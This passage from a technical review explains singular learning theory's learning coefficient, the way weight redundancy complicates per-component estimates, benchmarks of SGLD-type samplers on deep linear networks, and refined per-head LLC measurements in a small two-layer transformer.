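Each weight has learning coefficient 1/2 at both solutions. With v frozen, K = v²(u − 1/v)², which is quadratic in u for any v other than 0, and the same argument works for v with u frozen. The pair also has coefficient 1/2, because near either solution uv − 1 can replace one of the weights as a coordinate, and K is its square. The curvature affects only the constant in front of the volume law. At (10, 0.1), with a tolerance of 0.0001 on K, u alone can move by 0.1 either way and v alone by only 0.001.

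| Excess loss K | Trained (u, v) | u alone | v alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (uv)² | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (uv)² | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (uv)² | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (uv − 1)² | (10, 0.1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (uv − 1)² | (0.1, 10) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Estimates of the coefficient are less stable than the coefficient itself, because the estimator penalises movement away from the trained weights. This penalty, whose strength is γ, lowers the estimate more in directions where the loss changes slowly. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the estimate at (u, v) = (10, 0.1) is 0.08 for u and 0.50 for v, and at (0.1, 10) the two values are swapped. A difference between the estimates for two components may therefore reflect only how training happened to scale them.

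Setting either weight to zero raises K from 0 to 1, so ablation treats the two weights alike. But it counts the function twice, once for each weight, as it would for two circuits that a model needs jointly.

Training may not pick among these solutions at random, because many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and 2 at (1, 1), so weight decay favours the balanced solution, where both curvatures are 2. Weight decay therefore limits rescaling, but the weights of larger networks can also change in ways that affect neither the network's function nor the penalty.

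### From two weights to two matrices

A deep linear network replaces u and v with matrices and has no non-linear functions between them. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix G of the right size,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁

so G and its inverse can go between the layers without any change in the function. The hidden activations do change, from W₁x to GW₁x.

When the network has two inputs and both matrices are the identity, the first hidden neuron carries x₁ and the second carries x₂. If G is a rotation by 45 degrees, the neurons instead carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Each neuron now mixes both inputs, but the network computes the same function. Weight decay penalises both versions equally, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

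The double counting also gets worse with depth. Suppose a network has several layers, each an invertible d × d matrix, and the inputs vary in every direction. The data determine the d² entries of the product, so the whole network has coefficient d²/2. Any one layer can produce every small change in the product while the others are frozen, so its coefficient is also d²/2. With ten layers of width 100, each layer has coefficient 5,000 and the ten add up to 50,000, but the whole network's coefficient is 5,000.

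If the product has lower rank, free directions can interact as they do where the axes cross, and the coefficient becomes much harder to calculate. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) credits Miki Aoyagi with computing it in general. Because the coefficient is known, these networks serve as test cases for sampling methods.

Some weights in a transformer can also change without changing its output. In an attention head, the value matrix W_V reads information from the residual stream and the output matrix W_O writes it back. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these two matrices affect the output only through their product, W_O W_V. If the head works internally with h numbers per token, we can multiply W_V on the left by any invertible h × h matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse, and the product stays the same. This gives h² free directions,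 or 4,096 when h is 64.

da Silva and colleagues argue that this is why flatness measures that correct only for rescaling predict poorly how well transformers do on new data. Their own measure treats all settings related by these matrices as a single point, and they found that it correlated more strongly with performance on new data than earlier measures did.

This slack undermines claims about heads less than claims about individual matrices, because it lies within one head. Measuring W_V and W_O separately counts constraints twice, as in the linear network, but treating the whole head as the component counts them once. Slack can also exist between heads. If two heads in a layer attend to the same tokens on all the training data, part of what one head reads and writes can move to the other, so the data don't determine which head does which part of the job. For such a pair, Bushnaq and colleagues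 count 2h² further free directions when the value matrices have full rank.

### Three sources of slack in a trained network

Non-linear neurons rule out most of these mixtures. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, it is still always possible to reorder the neurons or suitably rescale each neuron's weights without changing the function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that part of the degeneracy of the loss surface comes from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself. Training can add degeneracy that the architecture does not guarantee, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

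Activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. For example, the activation of neuron 3 may equal the sum of the activations of neurons 1 and 2 on every training example. If a neuron in the next layer has its weights on neurons 1 and 2 raised by some amount and its weight on neuron 3 lowered by the same amount, its input on those examples stays the same. This holds separately for each neuron in the next layer, so if there are 100 of them, one such dependence creates 100 free directions.

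The dependence may fail on inputs unlike the training data, where the same change of weights would alter the output. Which weights are slack therefore depends partly on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce this problem, since it pushes weights towards zero when they act on directions that never vary in training.

The gradients of the output with respect to the weighted sums entering a layer's neurons may also be linearly dependent. If the output always responds equally to the sums entering neurons 1 and 2, then raising one sum and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect to first order. Each such dependence gives one direction of zero curvature for every neuron in the previous layer. Some of these directions may not be free, because the loss can still rise through third-order or higher terms, as it does in the two-weight example when both weights move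 away from zero together.

ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs act together as a small linear network whenever they are on, because each then passes its weighted sum through unchanged. As in the linear network, one can mix them with an invertible matrix and undo the mixture in the next layer, provided that no entry of the matrix is negative. This condition ensures that the mixed neurons fire on the same training examples as before, since adding positive sums gives a positive result and adding negative sums gives a negative one.

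A group of k such neurons has k² free directions if their weighted sums are independent, compared with k for the ordinary rescalings of k unrelated neurons. For three neurons, that is nine instead of three. If the activations feeding the group are linearly dependent, the count for activations already includes some of these nine directions, so adding the two counts would overstate the total.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider this list complete. They also propose new coordinates for each layer, called the interaction basis, to remove the slack caused by dependent activations and gradients. Exact dependences are rare in real networks. Most of the slack is approximate, and the learning coefficient does not measure it because the coefficient is a limit taken at ever smaller tolerances.

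### Counting parameters that matter at a chosen precision

Bushnaq and colleagues think the LLC must be modified before it can measure how many ways a network can implement the same function. That limit is one of their three reasons. The other two are that parameter settings with equal loss may compute different functions, and that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which training often doesn't reach.

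An artificial model with one weight w illustrates the problem of equal loss. Its output is cos w for one training input and sin w for the other, and the target for both is 0. The mean squared error is ½(cos² w + sin² w), which is 1/2 for every w. The LLC is therefore 0, which suggests that w does nothing, yet every small change in w changes both outputs. This can happen only because the model never reaches zero error, which is also true of language models.

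To deal with this, Bushnaq and colleagues compare the network with itself instead of with the right answers. Their behavioural loss is

L_B(w) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_w(x) − f_w₀(x)‖²

where f_w(x) is the output with weights w, w₀ stands for the trained weights, and the sum runs over the n training inputs. In the example, at w₀ = 0, this equals 1 − cos w, or about w²/2 for small w, and the coefficient is 1/2 as it should be. The behavioural loss is zero at the trained weights and cannot be negative, so those weights are always a minimum even if training stopped early. For language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions can replace the squared difference.

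Their answer to the problem of approximate slack is to measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

λ(ε) gives the local slope of log V(ε) against log ε. If V(ε) is exactly proportional to a power of ε, the slope equals that power at every tolerance. The effective parameter count is defined as 2λ(ε), with V computed from the behavioural loss. An ordinary weight that affects the output counts as one parameter, and a weight that can vary without affecting it counts as zero.

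Their example has one weight and the loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Solving L(w) < ε for w² gives

w² < ½ · (√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²)

V(ε) is twice the square root of the right-hand side, and differentiating its logarithm gives

λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + c²/√(c⁴ + 4ε))

For c = 0.1, λ is about 0.26 at ε = 10⁻², 0.36 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.495 at 10⁻⁶. The quartic term dominates at ε = 10⁻², where the weight counts as roughly half a parameter, but by 10⁻⁶ the quadratic term dominates and the weight counts as nearly a whole one. The standard LLC is 1/2, which does not show that the weight counts for less at larger tolerances.

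The two terms are equal when w = c, where each equals c⁴, so the change happens around ε = c⁴, here 0.0001. Bushnaq and colleagues give this threshold as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56, and the volume at small ε as 2√ε/c² instead of 2√ε/c. Both seem to be slips, and neither affects the limiting exponents of 1/4 and 1/2. But a reader using the printed threshold would expect λ to be near 1/2 at ε = 0.01, where it is actually near 1/4.

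The method requires a value for ε, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave how to choose it as an open problem. They suggest basing the choice on the question being studied. For example, a researcher who trains the same model from several random starts might set ε to about the size of the differences between the results.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) later applied a similar idea to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. It estimates the chance that random weights, drawn as they are before training, would give predictions within 0.01 nats of the trained model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The estimate counts only settings that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without the divergence exceeding 0.01 nats along the way. In a curved valley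 such as uv = 1, this leaves out many equivalent settings.

### Parts that do not interact

The two-weight networks that multiply their weights already reach zero error, so the behavioural loss of each is K itself, and using it leaves every entry in the table the same. A better measure of slack in the whole network is not enough to divide it into parts whose coefficients add up.

For effective parameter counts to add, the parts of the network have to be independent. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network of two modules with separate inputs and outputs. When the connections between the modules are held at zero, the behavioural loss is the sum of one term per module, and the effective parameter counts add, as Lin's rule implies. If the first module passes some of its activations to the second, a weight change in the first that previously left the loss unchanged may now disturb the second.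 Only changes that preserve those shared activations are certain to still leave the loss unchanged.

How much a connection matters depends on the tolerance ε. In a rough calculation that treats the shared activations as independent constraints, a connection of strength √ε or less counts as absent. Above that threshold, its effect in this calculation grows with the logarithm of its strength. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 has no effect, and one of strength 0.1 removes half as many free directions as one of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest searching for circuits by dividing a network into parts so that the total logarithmic strength of the connections between them is as small as possible.

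Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that training should favour modular networks, other things being equal, because slack in separate modules cannot interact, which makes the total larger. The argument is heuristic. They hold the connections between modules fixed, and varying these connections could create or remove slack that the calculation doesn't cover. They accept that for many real tasks the solution with the fewest effective parameters may not be modular.

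## Networks with known coefficients: how small a part the measurement can resolve

To check sampled estimates of the learning coefficient, researchers need networks large enough to make sampling difficult but simple enough that the true coefficient can be calculated algebraically.

### Exact coefficients

Calculating a learning coefficient exactly usually requires a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers. This is infeasible for most large models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the exceptions, including some mixture models and restricted Boltzmann machines, and adds an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives more exact values and suggests testing the SGLD estimator against them.

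Deep linear networks make the best test because they can have any number of layers and weights. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient of any perfect solution. Suppose there are N layers of equal width d, and the matrix they must learn has rank r, meaning that its output varies in r independent directions. The formula then reduces to

λ = rd − r²/2 + ((N + 1)(d − r)² + a(N − a)) / (4N)

where a is the remainder on dividing d − r by N. For ten layers of width 100, λ falls from 5,000 at full rank to 4,437.5 at rank 50 and 2,750 when the target is zero.

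Other perfect solutions to the same task can have higher coefficients. Take two layers of width 2 whose product should be zero. The coefficient is 3/2 if both matrices are zero, but 2 if the first is the identity and the second is zero, because the data then determine all four entries of the second. In their original test of the estimator, Lau and colleagues generated solutions at random and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's minimum, which may be lower than the true value at those points. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this with a later theorem that gives the coefficient at any solution.

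### A benchmark for five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and placed each at one of its most degenerate solutions. They also generated networks at arbitrary solutions, but only up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the true coefficient soon becomes too slow for larger ones. Random invertible matrices between the layers made the weights look more realistic without changing the coefficient. They ran each sampler for 50,000 steps, used only the last tenth, and scored the result by its relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, where λ is the true coefficient and λ̂ is the estimate.

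The five samplers were plain SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, gave less variable estimates, and more often ranked networks in the right order.

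The samplers ranked differently on the small networks, where the two momentum samplers did best overall. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at the less degenerate solutions but underestimated at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated at the less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. Both errors would tend to exaggerate the difference between a more and a less degenerate solution, so even a comparison of two estimates from the same sampler can be biased.

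The sampler diverges when each step overshoots zero and lands further away than it started. Without the noise and the spring, one SGLD step on the loss w² takes w to w(1 − s), where s is the step size times nβ. This is closer to zero from any starting point as long as s is below 2. On the loss w⁴, the step takes w to w(1 − 2sw²). With s = 0.01, this is closer to zero only if w is within 10 of zero. From 11, the sampler jumps to −15.6, then to 61, and keeps moving further away.

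The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster than linearly whenever there is more than one layer. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the assumption fails for these networks, and they regard why local sampling still gives good results as an open theoretical problem.

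*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that a stable sampler can still be biased by its step size. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the exact bias for the loss u². The estimate settles at 1/(2(1 − a)) instead of 1/2, where a is the step size, in Cai's slightly different convention, times nβ. For a = 0.1, the formula gives 0.556, and a simulation gave 0.555.

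The benchmark also leaves out some kinds of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the nearby set of solutions. The loss w⁴ doesn't follow this rule. It has one parameter and a single solution, so the rule would give 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4. Accurate estimates on deep linear networks therefore don't guarantee accurate estimates where the loss rises as a power higher than two.

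Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested the samplers on a language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer for which no true values are available. For one head, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at several step sizes and failed obviously when the step was too large. Plain SGLD can instead return a plausible but wrong number without warning.

### Temperature and resolution in large networks

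The inverse temperature β enters the estimate twice, once in the local posterior and once as a factor in front. In principle the two effects cancel, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that in practice they do not. The paper estimated the LLC of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The theoretically motivated setting, β = 1/log n, did not give stable estimates, so the paper used nβ = 30 with a spring of strength γ = 300. The resulting estimates were only in the hundreds, and the paper lists them as unrealistic.

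The spring is one likely reason, since directions with a curvature of γ/(nβ), here 10, contribute only half their full amount, and directions with lower curvature contribute less. The chains were also short, at 100 or 200 steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* shows the spring's effect on one trained model, where the estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of γ when only the sampler's settings changed.

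Comparing a part of a network with the whole is complicated when the two estimates use different values of γ. Ji and colleagues set γ by hand to 0.012 for one attention head of Pythia-1B and to 0.1 for the full model, with the same nβ. A direction therefore counts half at a curvature of about 0.007 for the head and about 0.056 for the model, so the two estimates differ in resolution as well as in the number of weights.

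Urdshals and colleagues therefore compared only checkpoints of a single model, using the same settings. As an independent check, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of at least 0.98. Both quantities increase during training, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. The result supports using the estimates to order checkpoints, but it doesn't support relying on their absolute size.

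### Removing noise from the loss

The standard estimator subtracts the loss at the trained weights, which is a poor baseline if training has not finished. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the standard estimate averaged −3,161 because the sampler kept reaching weights with lower loss than the trained weights.

An alternative from Toru Imai avoids the baseline by using the variance of the loss:

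λ̂ = (nβ)² · Var[Lₙ(w)]

Multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² gives λ, because the gamma distribution underlying the standard estimator has variance λ/(nβ)². Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the result. But researchers usually calculate the loss on small random batches, which adds noise, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies that noise.

Cai removes that noise by evaluating several independent batches at the same weights. Only the choice of batch can make their losses differ, so the differences show how much variance to subtract. In a test on the loss u², whose coefficient is 1/2, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, each average used 64 batches, and nβ was 10,000. The noise should therefore add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58. The coefficient for u²v² is also 1/2, but the logarithm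 in the volume law slows convergence. The exact value at this temperature and spring strength is 0.425, and the corrected estimate was 0.43.

Correcting for batch noise can reverse the trend in the variance estimate. Between epochs 40 and 100 of training on the digits, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, from 801 to 559 on average, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. At epoch 40, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate.

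Cai's method does not correct errors in the sampler's draws or remove the influence of the spring. A linear loss, which has no curvature, still gives a positive value that grows as the spring weakens. Cai therefore treats the results during training as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as learning coefficients.

### Whole network, block and unit

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tried to find the smallest part of a network for which sampling still works. The network was a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Its neurons use the squared ReLU, which squares the output of an ordinary ReLU. Some neurons were dead, meaning that their incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed to zero.

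| Weights that vary | Estimated coefficient | R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 116.7 ± 2.2 | 0.99 |
| One MLP block | 147 ± 2 | 0.99 |
| One dead neuron | negative | none |

R-hat compares the variation between separate sampling chains with the variation within each chain, and a value near 1 means the chains agree. The whole network and the block pass this test, but no setting gave a usable value for the dead neuron. A likely reason is that its weights hardly affect the loss near zero, so the rise the estimator has to detect is too small to distinguish from the noise.

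Agreement between chains doesn't make the other two values accurate. The estimate for one block is higher than the estimate for the network that contains it. This could not happen with a quadratic loss and identical settings, because freezing weights can only lower the estimate in that case. The excess must come from the shape of the loss, the settings or the sampler, and the small error ranges don't reflect it. The settings also didn't transfer to a similar network with a different activation function, GELU, where the estimate for the whole network was 157 ± 57, with an R-hat of 1.30.

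The method can still produce a result for a whole block that another measurement confirms. Shirodkar trained transformers on the same kind of task with seven optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. The MLP block had a median coefficient of 0.4 with one optimiser and between 17 and 756 with the others. In the networks with the low value, the layer normalisation before the MLP had scaled the MLP's input down to almost nothing, with a gain of 3 × 10⁻⁹ compared with 0.20 to 0.36 elsewhere. The MLP therefore received the same input for every token and could not contribute to the addition.

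### Measuring one direction at a time

Shirodkar's alternative needs no sampling. It takes a direction u in weight space, moves the weights from w₀ to w₀ + tu, and follows the Fisher information F along the way:

uᵀF(w₀ + tu)u ∝ t^(2(k−1))

If the output changes in proportion to tᵏ along a direction, the whole number k is the order of that direction. The output's rate of change is then proportional to t^(k−1), and the Fisher information, which depends on the square of that rate, is proportional to t^(2(k−1)). Plotted against t on logarithmic axes, the Fisher information is a straight line of slope 2(k − 1), which gives k. The loss rises as t^(2k), so the direction has coefficient 1/(2k), or 1/2 for an ordinary direction, which has k = 1.

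If one incoming and one outgoing weight of a dead neuron with a squared ReLU both grow as t, the activation grows as t² and the output as t³, so k = 3, the slope is 4 and the coefficient is 1/6. With an ordinary ReLU or GELU, k = 2.

To find a suitable direction, Shirodkar first uses two matrices for each layer, one describing how its inputs vary together and one describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together, and looks for directions with almost no variation. The scan then measures the Fisher information at 16 distances and fits the slope where the points lie closest to a straight line. The fit doesn't use the expected k, so comparing the result with theory is a fair test. In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where theory gives k equal to the number of layers, Shirodkar measured 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

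A dead direction can be a mixture of many neurons, as it was in a gelu transformer. A scan along that mixture gave k = 1.95, close to the true value of 2. A scan along a single coordinate gave k = 1.26, which would imply a coefficient of 0.40 instead of 0.25. A search that tests neurons one at a time would therefore miss the degeneracy or misjudge it.

The value 1/(2k) applies when the weights vary along a single line, but a neuron's weights can vary in more than one direction. If the neuron has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight c, its output is proportional to ca² and its loss to c²a⁴. The coefficient is 1/6 along the line a = c but 1/4 when both weights vary freely. To find the coefficient of a larger part, one must also know how its directions interact.

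Shirodkar adds the coefficients of independent directions and takes the smallest where directions cross. This rule gave the exact coefficient in twelve simple models but failed for linear networks with wide layers. For two layers of width 2 whose product should be zero, the rule gives 4, the value for a regular model with eight weights, but the true coefficient is 3/2. Shirodkar instead uses Aoyagi's formula for such linear networks and sampling for large networks.

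### Symmetries and unused capacity

A direction can also be flat because of an architectural symmetry. Along a straight symmetry the output never changes, so the Fisher information stays at zero for every t, whereas at a genuine singularity it starts at zero and then rises. A dead neuron whose outgoing weights are zero has both kinds of direction. Changing only its incoming weights has no effect on the output, but changing the incoming and outgoing weights together does.

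Curved symmetries are harder to recognise. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together leaves its attention pattern unchanged, but the equivalent settings lie on a curve, which a straight line soon leaves. The Fisher information along that line then rises with slope 2, as it does for a singularity with k = 2. Shirodkar tells the two apart by the size of the Fisher information, which in a vision transformer was about a million times smaller along the rotation than along an ordinary direction. The model, pretrained by others and fine-tuned by Shirodkar, had no dead neurons, and the flat directions Shirodkar identified in it were symmetries.

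The method works only if the network has a dead direction, and often it has none. In a transformer trained with the standard version of the Muon optimiser, none of the 24 candidate directions in the first block examined had a clear order. A modified version of the optimiser produced hundreds of dead directions on the same task. Shirodkar expects ordinary language-model pretraining to leave few, because the networks are still filling their capacity when training stops. The scan also tests only directions that a detector has proposed, and Shirodkar found no clean example of a dead attention head to test.

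Dead directions, where they exist, show which capacity the network leaves unused. The weights that perform the modular addition are live, so even a complete list of dead directions would not include them.

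## A two-layer transformer: the complexity of each attention head

A list of dead directions leaves out the weights that affect a network's output. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the refined LLC in October 2024, used it to compare these weights in a small language model, one attention head at a time. This was the first attempt to estimate the LLC for parts of a language model. Nobody knows the true coefficients of such a model, so the estimates can only be checked against what the heads do.

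### The model and its stages

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. It has about 3 million weights, a residual stream of 256 numbers per token, and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Training lasted 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. In a label such as 1:6, 1 is the layer and 6 is the head, both counted from 0.

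Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had already divided this training run into five stages. They estimated the whole model's LLC at many points during training, smoothed the curve, and put a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change in the model |
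|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No large change found |

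The loss falls in every stage. In LM3 the LLC falls too, even though the model is starting to build something new. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interaction between heads is involved, but they do not explain the fall. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* describes a similar fall in a transformer that sorts numbers, as its heads specialise.

The estimate rises by only about 58 over the whole run, in a model with 3 million weights. As with the Pythia models, such a small number probably reflects the resolution of the measurement more than how many weights matter.

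### Freezing everything except one head

The refined LLC follows the same halving rule as in the two-weight examples, but the experimenter now chooses the distribution of text q used to measure the loss, as well as the component V whose weights vary.

If V is one head and q is the training data, this is the weight-refined LLC. If V is the whole network and q is other data, such as computer code, it is the data-refined LLC. Researchers can also combine the two by measuring a single head on code.

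At each step, the sampler computes the usual SGLD update and then discards the part that would move any weight outside the head. To measure the head's complexity on code, it draws batches from code for both the gradient and the average loss. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and ran four chains of 200 draws each.

In the formula from Ji and colleagues, a direction with a curvature of about 6.7 contributes half its full amount to the estimate at these settings. A direction with a much lower curvature μ contributes about 0.075μ. The estimate for a head therefore combines a count of its tightly constrained directions with a weighted sum of the curvatures of the rest.

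Changing the data can also violate the definition's assumption that the trained weights are a minimum of the loss on q, at least in the directions that belong to the head. Training minimises the loss on the whole mixture, so the loss on code alone will usually have some slope at those weights. The sampler drifts down this slope, which lowers the estimate. For a constant slope g, the estimate falls by (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, or 4.5‖g‖² at these settings. A head could therefore have a low value on code either because it does little for code or because training on code alone would move its weights.

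Wang and colleagues don't claim that the sizes of their estimates are accurate, partly because weights in the middle of training are unlikely to be at a minimum, but they expect heads with higher estimates to have higher true coefficients. Even this ranking may be wrong, because the spring that keeps the sampler near the trained weights makes the estimate depend on how training scaled those weights. Plain SGLD was also not the most reliable sampler for ranking large networks in Hitchcock and Hoogland's later benchmark.

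### Heads that copy and heads that memorise

Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token, and head 0:5 attends to the current token. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, which rely on the previous-token heads.

Wang and colleagues call the other eleven heads "multigram heads". A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". To find out which patterns a head helps predict, they replaced its output with its average output and found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They then sorted these tokens by pattern with a program and inspected the results by hand. For head 1:5, 98% of the tokens closed a pair of brackets, quotation marks or something similar. Head 1:3 mostly completes pairs of words such as "neither … nor". Head 0:7 also seems to help predict brackets, although the program assigned only 23% of its tokens to such patterns.

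This sorting can serve as a check because none of it used the LLC. The heads' LLC curves look alike early in training and separate later. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar change in attention, where all heads first focus on the most informative positions and then develop different patterns.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the curves alone would reveal the head types. They joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on code, then clustered the results with four algorithms, one layer at a time. In layer 1, clustering into two groups separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so this split is unlikely to be luck. With more groups, heads 1:3 and 1:5 formed a pair, which fits their similar roles, but the remaining multigram heads split into pairs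 with no obvious meaning.

The match was looser in layer 0. With two groups, multigram head 0:0 ended up with the previous-token and current-token heads, and the algorithms disagreed about which head to split off next. The grouping of 0:0 may partly reflect a real difference, because early in training it attended mostly to spaces and behaved unlike the other multigram heads. But Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, since standard clustering scores worked poorly with only eight curves per layer, so some of the agreement in layer 0 may come from that choice.

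In layer 1, the curves for the induction and bracket heads finish lower than those for the heads that memorise many multigrams. An induction head follows one rule that works for any repeated sequence, whereas a memorising head has to store information about each phrase. If the LLC counts the bits needed to specify the weights more precisely, the memorising head should have the higher value.

Among the multigram heads, those with higher values also had more distinct multigrams in their lists of affected tokens. The comparison covers only a handful of heads, and the count leaves out anything outside a head's top 1,000 tokens. In the podcast episode *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said researchers had also found that, in two other kinds of small task, the LLC rises with the amount a model memorises.

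### Code separates two induction heads

On the Pile, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, finish training with almost the same value. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. They expected lower values for heads whose multigrams are rare in code. Both predictions held for layer 1. The two induction heads also had different values on code, with 1:6 clearly higher.

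This suggested that 1:6 handles the kinds of repetition found in code, and ablation gave some support. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1:7. This evidence comes from selected examples, so it is weaker than a measured difference.

A check on timing is more convincing. On code, the curve for 1:7 rises and peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To test whether the heads form at different times, the researchers removed each in turn and measured how well the model still used earlier text, by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. With 1:7 removed, the model's use of earlier text improved at about the time the curve for 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 removed, it improved at about the time the curve for 1:7 peaked.

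Wang and colleagues suggest that code in the training data may have shaped head 1:6. Testing this would require changing the training data, because measuring a trained head on code doesn't show what the head would have become without training on code. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found that training data had such an effect in a simpler task, where the gaps between adjacent numbers in the sorted lists determine which types of specialised components form.

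Other data were less informative than code. For Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts and several human languages, the whole model's LLC curve was close to the original curve shifted up or down.

### From falling curves to a circuit

A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, so a one-layer transformer learns them too. Closing nested brackets in the right order may require heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3, and Wang and colleagues reasoned that some heads might then stop predicting simple multigrams to free capacity for working with heads in the other layer.

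To look for this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. The loss became the average over contexts x of

KL( M(x) ‖ f_w(x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, M(x) is the one-layer model's prediction and f_w(x) is the two-layer model's. On this loss, a head's LLC should reflect how much its weights encode about patterns simple enough for one layer. During LM3, the value began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while it was still rising for the heads in layer 1.

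The fall alone did not identify a circuit, because the previous-token, current-token and induction heads also showed large falls relative to their values on ordinary text. Those heads' later roles easily explain their falls. The falls in the layer 0 multigram heads were harder to explain, because ablation showed that these heads were still used for multigrams at the end of training. Wang and colleagues guessed that they had started to pass information to the multigram heads in layer 1, and tested this with techniques that don't use the LLC.

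Repeating the ablations at different points in training showed that some heads changed roles. At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 damaged the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, those words had disappeared from the list for 0:7, and removing it instead damaged the prediction of the same kinds of brackets as removing 1:5. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but head 1:0 later did this instead.

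Another technique, path patching, tests a particular route between heads:

1. Replace the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads with their averages and record what head 1:5 then produces.
2. Run the model normally, but substitute the recorded output for head 1:5's own.
3. Compare the loss with that of an unaltered run.

Any increase in loss must come from the input that head 1:5 did not receive, because everything else in the final run is normal. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the loss rose from around the time the heads appeared to change roles. On sentences without nesting, it also rose during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of training.

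The last check compares weight matrices. If W describes what an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and M describes how a later head uses the stream to decide where to attend, their composition score is

‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖)

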